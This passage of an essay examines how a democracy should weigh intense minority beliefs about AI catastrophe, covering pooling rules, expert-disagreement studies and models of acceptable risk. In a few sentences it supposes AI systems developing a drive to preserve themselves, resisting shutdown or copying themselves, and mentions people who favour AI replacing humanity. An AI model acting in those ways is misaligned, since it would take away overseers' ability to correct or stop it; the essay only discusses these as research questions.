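The example also assumes that everyone counts only their own gains and losses. Wolff's problem returns if some people don't. A worried voter who asks what is best for the town will count 19 units for each of its 100 people, and may honestly report a strength of 1,900. If the other 99 each report −0.9, she outweighs them all. Anyone summing intensities would therefore need to ask people only about their own lives, which is a poor fit for voters whose concern is for humanity as a whole.

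### Three ways to combine the same estimates

When stakes are equal, adding up intensities is a disguised form of *opinion pooling*, which means combining several people's credences into one by a rule. If a voter's credence is p, a slowdown is worth 100p − 1 to her. Adding this up for 100 voters gives:

**Sum of intensities = 100 × (100 × average credence − 1)**

The average credence in the town is (10 × 20% + 90 × 0.1%) ÷ 100 = 2.09%. A slowdown loses the town 1 unit and may prevent a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. A town that sums intensities therefore slows down AI, just as a single person who thought the risk was 2.09% would.

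Majority voting instead follows the *median* credence, that of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from least to most worried. Each person votes for a slowdown if she puts the risk above 1%, so the slowdown passes when more than half the town does. Here the median is 0.1%.

Statisticians and philosophers have proposed other rules. One of the best known averages the logarithms of people's odds and converts the result back into a probability. The worried group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which has a natural logarithm of about −1.39. The others' 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, which has a natural logarithm of about −6.91. With 10 people in the worried group and 90 in the other, the average is −6.35, or a probability of about 0.17%.

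| Rule | Credence the town acts on | Slow down? | Worried people needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of intensities (average credence) | 2.09% | Yes | 5 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.17% | No | 42 |
| Majority vote (median credence) | 0.1% | No | 51 |

The last column shows how many people would have to put the risk at 20% for each rule to produce a slowdown, if everyone else stayed at 0.1%. That number differs enormously between rules, although each rule treats everyone's estimate the same way.

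The ordinary average depends mostly on the people with high credences. If the 90 sceptics changed their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the ordinary average would fall only from 2.09% to 2%, while the log-odds average would fall from 0.17% to about 1 in 290,000. On the log-odds scale, moving from one in a thousand to one in a million is a big change, because it takes a lot of evidence to justify.

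That difference also shows that the phrase "strong belief" is ambiguous. A person who puts the risk at 20% has a strong preference about the slowdown but thinks the disaster probably won't happen. The sceptics barely care about the slowdown but are 99.9% sure it won't. If beliefs earned extra weight for certainty, the sceptical majority would get it. The log-odds rule nearly does this, since credences near 0% or 100% affect it most.

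Both averages also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the worried group claimed to be certain of disaster, the ordinary average would rise to 10.09%. Under the log-odds rule, one sceptic who claimed exactly zero risk would bring the whole town's credence to zero. Majority voting is much less vulnerable to this, because a worried voter who claims 100% instead of 20% still has only one vote.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

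Adding up preferences is difficult even when everyone wants the same thing and there is no minority to consider. The *Pareto principle*, which economists usually treat as indisputable, holds that if every member of society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997), Mongin (2015) argued that the principle fails in cases of *spurious unanimity*, where people agree only because they disagree about something else.

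In his example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and ideas that the old way of life will disappear, and they are looking forward to it. The rest value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but whichever prediction is correct, about half the country may be horrified by the result.

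Mongin argues that a preference is not by itself a reason for anyone else to act. An observer deciding on the country's behalf needs reasons, and the Pareto principle allows her to take them only from the people themselves. Here their reasons conflict. She may still decide that the bridge is a good idea, but only by siding with one group's reasons, and her decision then rests on those reasons rather than on the unanimous vote. He also showed that if two people have different credences and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they would agree for conflicting reasons.

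*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and dying at −5. Each is 85% sure he will win, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both prefer to fight.

Summing intensities would favor the duel, with a total of +0.2. Yet one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, for a total of −4 whoever wins. The first total is positive only because it uses a different probability for each man, and those probabilities cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues concluded only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society must stop it.

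Economists had already found a problem with the full Pareto principle, which requires society to respect every unanimous preference. When beliefs differ, a society with consistent preferences based on probabilities and values can generally follow the principle only by taking its probabilities or its values from a single person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that respecting unanimity without ignoring somebody is still difficult even with a more flexible kind of social preference.

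Gilboa and colleagues avoided this result by weakening the principle so that society has to follow a unanimous view only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They proved that society must then take one weighted sum of people's values and another of their credences, and combine the two. For the duel, equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning and an average value of −2 for either result, so society prefers no duel.

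Their result shows that society can take account of a minority's unusual credences as well as its interests. They worried that if combining everyone's views were impossible, a president with a bare majority might feel free to ignore everyone else. With equal weights, their rule would also give the town a credence of 2.09% and lead to a slowdown. But the theorem does not require equal weights and, without further conditions, even allows society to give a minority's credences no weight. It also does not settle whether more reliable estimates should count for more.

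*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler 2013), a later paper by two of the same economists with a third, explains why conflicting tastes and conflicting beliefs deserve different treatment. It compares two trades. In the first, Alice likes apples, Bob likes bananas, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they bet a dollar on it. The two trades are mathematically identical, and everyone expects to gain from them. But at least one of the two estimates of the oil price must be wrong, whereas tastes can't be wrong.

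They propose approving a trade only if there is some belief that everyone could share and still want the trade. The bet on oil fails because no shared probability would make both Ann and Bill expect to gain. Another of their examples passes even though the two people disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it has a 90% chance of success. Barry puts the chance at 30% and agrees to finance it in return for half the profits. Both would still want the deal if they shared either estimate.

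The town's two disputes differ in whether a shared belief could end them. No shared belief would reconcile the data centre's neighbours with everyone else, because they already agree on all the facts. On the slowdown, any shared credence would unite the whole town, in favour if it were above 1% and against if it were below. The conflict over AI exists only because people's beliefs differ, which is also why the duellists agreed to fight.

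### What the choice of rule depends on

The theorem about averaging credences doesn't settle which pooling rule to use, because averaging has a flaw of its own. Suppose researchers discover a warning sign in AI systems, and everyone in the town agrees that it is ten times as likely to appear if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, everyone should multiply their odds by ten. The worried group's credence rises from 20% to about 71%, and the sceptics' rises from 0.1% to 0.99%.

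The new average is 8.0%. But if the town had first adopted 2.09% as its official estimate and then applied the same evidence, it would have reached 17.6%. The result depends on whether the town averages before or after learning the evidence, which makes it hard to stick to a plan. Averaging log-odds gives 1.7% either way.

Dietrich (2021) proved a general version of this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. A group that updates its beliefs as a rational person would, and meets a few other conditions, must combine credences by a weighted geometric average. The log-odds rule is the simplest case. The theorem does not apply when there are only two possible states of the world, but the town has four, because a disaster may or may not be coming and the warning sign may or may not appear.

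The rule can determine policy. After the warning sign, the log-odds average is above 1% and supports a slowdown, while the sceptics, at 0.99%, would still narrowly vote it down. However, Dietrich's argument is about consistency, not accuracy, because a town that starts with a poor estimate can update it perfectly and still be badly wrong for a long time.

No kind of averaging is reliable when people have different evidence. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%, because the other person probably drew black too, and zero is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because hers is probably the only one.

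If both people answer 10%, every averaging rule gives 10%. But an observer who understands the set-up will realise that both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two and the right answer is 100%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the weakened Pareto principle, which can require society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they shared their private information.

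How to combine estimates of AI risk therefore depends on why they differ. If the worried group and the sceptics know different things, combining their evidence could justify a credence below 0.1% or above 20%, which no average of their estimates could produce. If they have all seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, there is no further evidence to combine, and the town has to judge how far to trust each group's interpretation. Someone who proposes summing intensities has already made that judgement by choosing the ordinary average, perhaps without noticing.

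### Whether anyone can correct the voters

A defender of the minority can object to treating belief-driven intensity as an error that a better-designed democracy would remove. On this view, voters' own estimates deserve respect because nobody neutral is in a position to correct them. A government that wants the dam is not impartial about whether the concrete is sound. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that sell it, and others work for organisations that campaign against it.

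Economists have no solution to this problem. Gilboa and colleagues write that they know of no objective way to measure the probability that oil will cost more than $100 next year. Forecasters can at least study a long history of oil prices, but they have no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence.

Beliefs also affect how people vote on almost everything. Voters support a tax cut because they expect it to help the economy, or a war because they expect to win it. As Gilboa and colleagues observe, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree about how to achieve them. If officials discounted every preference that depended on a disputed prediction, they would discount most preferences about national policy.

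Letting anyone discount voters' beliefs carries a risk. Turner (2024), writing about John Stuart Mill's views on voting, argues that people who defend democracy only by its results have no robust reason to oppose excluding some citizens from voting altogether. If removing the worst-informed tenth of voters would improve policy, they would have to favour it. A government that could give less weight to voters it considered alarmist could also do so to voters it considered complacent.

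The reply is convincing as a defence of people's right to vote on their own estimates. Even Mongin, who thought spurious unanimity was no guide to what is good for people, doubted that it was a reason to abandon the principle that political decisions should come from the people. A democratic decision can be legitimate even when voters' beliefs conflict and some of those beliefs are wrong.

The reply also means that the 90 sceptics can't dismiss the minority's intensity as a simple mistake like Ron's, because no neutral authority has confirmed the sceptics' own estimate of 0.1% either.

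But respect for everyone's estimate is not a reason to give the minority extra weight, because the sceptics' estimates deserve the same respect. All three pooling rules treat everyone's estimate equally, in the sense that the result would stay the same if any two people swapped credences. Equal respect is therefore not a basis for choosing whether the town should act on 2.09%, 0.17% or 0.1%.

Each of the data centre's neighbours knows better than anyone else what constant noise would do to her life, and the rest of the town accepts what she says about it. The people who fear an AI disaster don't have this authority, because their claim is about something that would happen to everyone. Some of them may know far more about AI than the people around them, but others can question and test that expertise.

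Some estimates can be better than others even without a neutral referee. Gilboa and colleagues think people can reasonably debate probabilities and try to convince one another. In Mongin's urn example, the two people would correct their mistake as soon as they heard each other's answers. If the worried minority wants its 20% estimate to count for more than ten votes, it has to give the other 90 people a reason to trust that estimate.

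## Whether the dispute over AI catastrophe is about facts

When the town voted on slowing down AI, everyone had the same amount to lose, so only their different estimates of the odds of catastrophe could explain why they voted differently. In real disputes, two people who give different odds may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, and one may have less to lose. If values or interests explain most of the disagreement, the campaigners' intensity is not mainly belief-driven, and most of the conflict would remain even if everyone accepted the same odds.

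### What podcast guests disagree about

One way to find out is to analyze the arguments people make. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using the Lex Fridman podcast, which features interviews, often two or three hours long, with researchers, executives and writers. They released a first version in December 2025 and a revised version in September 2026. The revised version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

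Language models did the reading. Two of them separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their answers and produced the final version. The models sorted premises into five types:

- current facts, such as that no complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely;
- forecasts, such as that superintelligence will arrive gradually;
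- causal claims, such as that good AI systems could stop rogue ones;
- definitions, such as what counts as a genuine relationship;
- values, such as that human company is better than a machine's.

They also filled in premises that a guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.

The researchers then paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones. Leaving out pairs from the same speaker left 9,182. The models judged that in 7,526 of these, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. For each such pair, they looked for premises that clashed and marked a clash as a *root* disagreement if settling the others would not resolve it.

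For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the risk of catastrophe, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of them fundamental. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could restrain rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

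Koçak and colleagues did the same for arguments about jobs and about AI companions:

| Type of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

Definitions make up the remainder. The figures are shares of root disagreements, except that the 33.4% for companionship covers all clashes.

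On extinction, about 85% of root disagreements concern what is true now, what will happen or what causes what. The guests mostly accept each other's account of the present but draw opposite conclusions about the future. Claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements.

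The companionship results suggest that the method can detect a conflict of values when there is one. Eugenia Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements she relied on, but he thought real human interaction was preferable. But this part of the study compared only 36 optimistic conclusions with 29 pessimistic ones, so the high share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

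### What the podcast study could have missed

The guests on one podcast do not represent the people who campaign about AI, let alone voters. The study also covers only the reasons people state. An investor who opposes regulation will usually talk about engineering and economics rather than his shares, so interests are almost impossible to detect with this method.

Relying on language models adds some uncertainty. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. But they checked the arguments against summaries the models had also written, and did not check how the models later classified the clashes.

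Speakers may also leave their values unstated, which would make a moral conflict look like a factual one. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models inferred missing premises, including 42.5% of the value premises in the data. That is a reasonable answer, but a model can only infer the values an argument depends on, not the ones that made the speaker want to believe it.

A bigger problem is that the study compared conclusions about how dangerous AI is, and people who disagree about that will naturally disagree mostly about facts. Suppose two guests both put the risk at 10%, but only one thinks it is worth taking to get new medicines. The models might well label both guests' conclusions about extinction pessimistic and so never pair them, and the study would miss a serious disagreement about values.

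On the other hand, the values category includes some premises that are not moral. For example, the models classified Marc Andreessen's argument that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof as a value, although it is a view about evidence. Moral disagreement may therefore account for less than 11.1% of the roots. The study is good evidence that people disagree about the *likelihood* of catastrophe for empirical reasons, but it shows much less about why they disagree over policy.

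### An eight-week attempt to agree

If the dispute is empirical, well-informed people who discuss it for long enough might be expected to move closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The town's credences were based on its results.

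The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

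The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explained little of even this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

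Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

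The two groups were much closer on the long run. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters for policy because people have much longer to prepare for a danger that is centuries away.

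Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups started from different general views of the world. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group thought the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was for many large mammals when humans reached their continents.

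The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common either view is. The failure to converge is also less unusual than it sounds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it covers said beliefs had shifted during their own collaborations, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

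Later research with other methods has broadly supported the finding that the dispute is about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as evidence that they did not simply overlook hidden values, since two months of argument would have given those values many chances to emerge. A weakness of both projects is that they studied how likely a catastrophe was, not how much people should sacrifice to prevent one.

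### Two pictures of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could always turn off if it misbehaved. The other thought of it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. These are empirical beliefs, and they were strongly linked to how seriously people took catastrophic risk.

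The clusters were not complete opposites. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the 43% who thought such risks were generally overstated could consistently agree with this too.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew less about the idea were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

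He also asked participants to read a short article, either a warning about advanced technology or a mainstream news story. Their opinions hardly changed, and he could not show that any of the articles had an effect. Similarly, weeks of reading in the adversarial collaboration changed participants' opinions little more.

The survey has serious limits. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. He also warns that rapid progress in AI can quickly make such surveys out of date. Because most of his nine statements were about how AI will behave or how serious the danger is, the survey had little chance of finding a disagreement about values.

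### Whether to count people who do not exist yet

There is some evidence that values also divide people. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compare researchers who concentrate on present harms, such as biased algorithms, with researchers who concentrate on losing control of advanced AI. They think a root difference is how probable each group considers uncontrollable AI. But they also find that the groups tend to have different values, whatever probabilities their members assign. Those worried about control lean towards protecting the largest number of people, including future generations, while those worried about present harms give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. The three stress that these are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither.

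Counting future generations can greatly change how bad extinction seems. Extinction would kill roughly 8 billion living people. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) puts the loss very roughly at 10 trillion lives if it includes people who would otherwise be born later. On that estimate, someone who counts future lives equally thinks extinction is about 1,250 times as bad as someone who counts only the living does.

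Whether people count future lives can matter more than the gap between the two camps' estimates of the risk. A worried person who gives a 20% chance of extinction and counts only the living expects a loss of 1.6 billion lives. A sceptic who gives a 0.12% chance but also counts future lives expects a loss of 12 billion. The sceptic thinks extinction is far less likely, but she has more reason to want to prevent it.

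No evidence about AI could settle whether failing to create happy people is a loss. Many people think a death is terrible because of what the person who dies loses, and someone who is never born loses nothing in that way. *Longtermists*, who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, usually do consider it a loss when happy people are never created. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many of them consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. But the paper also points out that doubts about the danger from AI would strengthen the case for working on poverty, global health or climate change instead, so even longtermists' priorities depend partly on facts.

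### How stakes vary with age and health

People can also disagree about AI because they would gain or lose different amounts. Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for his concern with future generations, sets them aside in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to ask what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing.

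His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching it now increases life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below about 97%.

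That figure depends on the assumed benefit. If success raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three, assuming life got no better in other ways. That is still higher than the worried group's estimate of the danger.

Waiting might be better than launching immediately, because researchers could use the time to make AI safer. But some people would die in the meantime. For someone who cares only about how long she can expect to live, Bostrom derives the best time to wait:

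**Best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)]**

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is launched today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The person's yearly chance of dying is m before the launch and n after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, she should not wait at all.

Bostrom used average figures, but the formula also shows how much individuals can differ. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year:

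| Years the person can expect to live without superintelligence | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 13 years |

Even if they agree on every fact, a person with 10 years left to live should want superintelligence much sooner than a person with 60, so the difference between them is interest-driven. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. A government that gave priority to the worst-off would therefore have a reason to launch sooner.

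The possibility that AI could greatly extend life complicates the argument that young people should, in fairness, have more power over AI because they have more years to lose. An 80-year-old has less to lose from extinction, but a ten-year delay in developing AI could take away her only chance of a much longer life, so young and old may both have a great deal at stake, on opposite sides.

It is less clear that people's opinions follow these interests. Bostrom notes that groups may hold different beliefs about the risk, and that an old person may prefer a delay for the sake of a grandchild. In the Clearer Thinking survey, personal circumstances such as age were weak predictors of who worried about AI. Most voters have probably never considered that AI might let them live for centuries.

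### How much risk is acceptable

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of what people care about. Haggstrom himself cares about future generations, and suspects the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Bostrom thinks few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, and in a version of the model that includes this caution, the best waits are somewhat longer. Both men also recognise that the analysis is incomplete. In a note introducing the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

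Accepting some risk can still be rational when future generations are counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Whether the dispute over *policy* is about facts therefore depends on how much risk each person would accept. Imagine three people deciding whether to support a halt:

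| | Highest risk she would accept | At the sceptics' 0.12% | At the worried group's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who hopes for a cure | 33% | Opposes a halt | Opposes a halt |
| An ordinary voter | 1% | Opposes a halt | Supports a halt |
| A person who counts future generations | 0.01% | Supports a halt | Supports a halt |

Only the voter would change sides if she adopted the other camp's estimate. The patient and the person who counts future generations could spend months comparing forecasts without learning why they disagree.

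Some participants in the adversarial collaboration may have been closer on policy than their estimates suggest. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. People who think like this could agree on precautions without agreeing on the odds, although they might still disagree about something as expensive as a long halt.

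Even so, beliefs probably explain most of the campaigners' unusual intensity. A typical campaigner who accepted the 0.12% estimate would have much less reason to put AI ahead of everything else, unless she also gave great weight to future generations. A typical voter who accepted the 20% estimate would presumably become far more alarmed without changing her values.

### Whether replacement by AI would be a loss

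A few people have a more basic disagreement, about whether the end of human control, or even of humanity, would be bad. Haggstrom mentions "successionists", who favour replacing the human race with AI. A successionist could accept the campaigners' forecast and welcome it.

The collaboration's participants also forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some participants might not see this as a bad outcome. Human control might end because machines had killed everyone, or because people had gradually handed decisions to machines that served them well.

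Part of the disagreement about AI replacing humanity is factual, since it may depend on whether AI systems can have experiences. Many people who would mourn humanity anyway would think its loss even worse if nothing conscious replaced it. But someone who is sure that machines could be happy may still want her own species to survive, and her disagreement with people who would accept replacement is about values.

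Disagreements about the moral status of AI do not seem to drive the wider dispute. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare that people should care about, but respondents' answers to this question had little correlation with their other beliefs about AI. People can also care about an AI's welfare without being successionists, who want AI to replace humanity. Successionism is probably too rare to explain much of the disagreement among voters.

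### Facts that nobody can check in time

Even where the dispute is about facts, evidence may not resolve it before a government has to act. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a factual question, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. But people may not be able to look at similar cases or wait for the result, as they can in most factual disputes that democracies face.

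The Texas voters who expected a data centre to raise their electricity bills were making a forecast too. Researchers could examine what happened to bills in towns that already have data centres, and the voters could check their own bills after a year. If the forecast was wrong, the utility could change its prices. Nearly half the root disagreements about jobs were also forecasts, but employment statistics are published every month, and a government can change course if they get worse.

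Human extinction has no precedent, so forecasters have to decide which other events are relevant. The sceptics looked to the slow pace of most historical change, and the worried group looked to the extinction of other species. Each group can accept the other's account of history and still deny that it is a good guide to AI.

A catastrophe would settle the dispute too late for anyone to use the answer, and several years without one would do little to settle it. Suppose that in 2023 a worried person put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, spread evenly over the years. After ten years without one, she should still put the chance for the remaining years at about 18%. If governments had imposed strict controls in the meantime, she could also say that the controls had worked.

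Indirect evidence can help. Koçak and colleagues point out that research can narrow disagreements about causes, and that forecasts can change as evidence accumulates. For example, laboratories can test whether AI systems resist being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such evidence by asking participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together.

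One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, because they trusted demonstrations more than theory, while years of progress without one would make the worried group worry less. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

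Bayes' rule shows why the gap is hard to close. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 830. To reach the worried group's odds of 1 to 4, she would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence that strong may not exist until it is nearly too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the two sides may also disagree about how strong a given piece of evidence is.

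*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, under which perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they started with the same credences and their current credences and rationality are common knowledge among them. The paper calls the assumption of identical starting credences problematic. The worried group and the sceptics began with different ideas of how the world works, so they could understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

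In practice, a government follows the sceptics' estimate if it waits for proof of danger before restricting AI, and the worried group's if it requires proof of safety before allowing further development. Neither kind of proof is likely to arrive in time, so governments have to decide whose judgement to trust while the facts are still in dispute.

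## Whether strong conviction is a sign of being right

When nobody can check the facts in time, the strength of a minority's conviction might be a clue to whether it is right. People who have studied a danger for years usually care about it more than people who have never thought about it, so intensity could be a rough sign of knowledge. On this argument, the 400 voters who expect the dam to burst have no more to lose than anyone else, but they deserve extra weight because listening to them would help the valley reach the right answer.

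In 1996, the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave one reason to expect people who take part in politics to be better informed. Suppose everyone wants the same result but some people know more than others. Someone who knows nothing useful does best not to vote, because her vote might cancel out that of someone better informed. If people did this, most of those who took part would know something useful. But a person may also take part because a false rumour has frightened her.

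### How much weight a reliable voter deserves

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a group can be more reliable than its members. His *jury theorem* applies to a question with two possible answers, where each voter has the same chance of being right and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

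The theorem seems to count against minorities. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, argues that the size of a majority can be evidence that should persuade the losing side. Each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), where p is each voter's chance of being right. The dam won by 600 votes to 400, a margin of 200. If each voter is right 51% of the time and the odds were even before the vote, the odds after it are about 3,000 to 1 that the concrete is sound. The 400 would have to give up their fear unless they could show that they know more than the 600, or that the 600 all relied on the same engineer.

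Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 what to do when some voters are more reliable than others. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each voter this weight and follows the side with the larger total:

**Weight = ln(p / (1 − p))**

| How often the voter is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
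| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The rule uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying. One voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while five who are right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03. If all five disagree with her, she is still slightly more likely to be right, with a probability of 54%, but a sixth dissenter would make her more likely to be wrong.

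A small minority can therefore deserve to win if the majority knows little enough. In the town that voted on slowing down AI, 10 people wanted a slowdown and 90 didn't. If the 90 were right 51% of the time on such questions, the 10 would need to be right about 59% of the time to outweigh them. If the 90 were right 60% of the time, the 10 would need to be right more than 97% of the time.

The formula has no term for how much a voter cares or how sure she feels, so intense voters get extra weight only where they are also more reliable. Relying on voters' own estimates of their reliability could badly distort the result. A voter who is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 99% of the time would claim a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote eleven neighbours who are as reliable as she is.

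People can also care intensely about AI risk without being sure of much. Daniel Kokotajlo is an author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances very quickly. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, in January 2026 he put a 10% chance on superintelligence arriving before 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2195.

### When confidence helps a group

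Some experiments support listening to whoever is surer. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of striped patches and asked which display contained a patch with stronger contrast. Each person answered alone. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When both partners saw about equally well, the pair did better than its better member, even without being told which answers were correct.

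The researchers explained the results with a simple model in which partners tell each other how confident they are and go with the surer one. If s₁ and s₂ measure how well each can see the difference, the pair's joint performance is:

**Joint sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2**

Two equally good observers together do 41% better than either alone. If one is half as good as the other, the pair does only 6% better than its better member, and if one is less than about 41% as good, talking makes the pair do worse than its better member would alone. An experiment that added visual noise to one partner's display confirmed this. The partner with the poor view still sometimes felt sure, and the other gave that confidence too much weight.

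Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered questions separately, without discussion, and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This method beat the better member of each pair on questions that most people got right, but made the answers worse on questions that most people got wrong. For example, if one person confidently named Sydney as the capital of Australia and the other hesitantly suggested Canberra, the method would choose Sydney.

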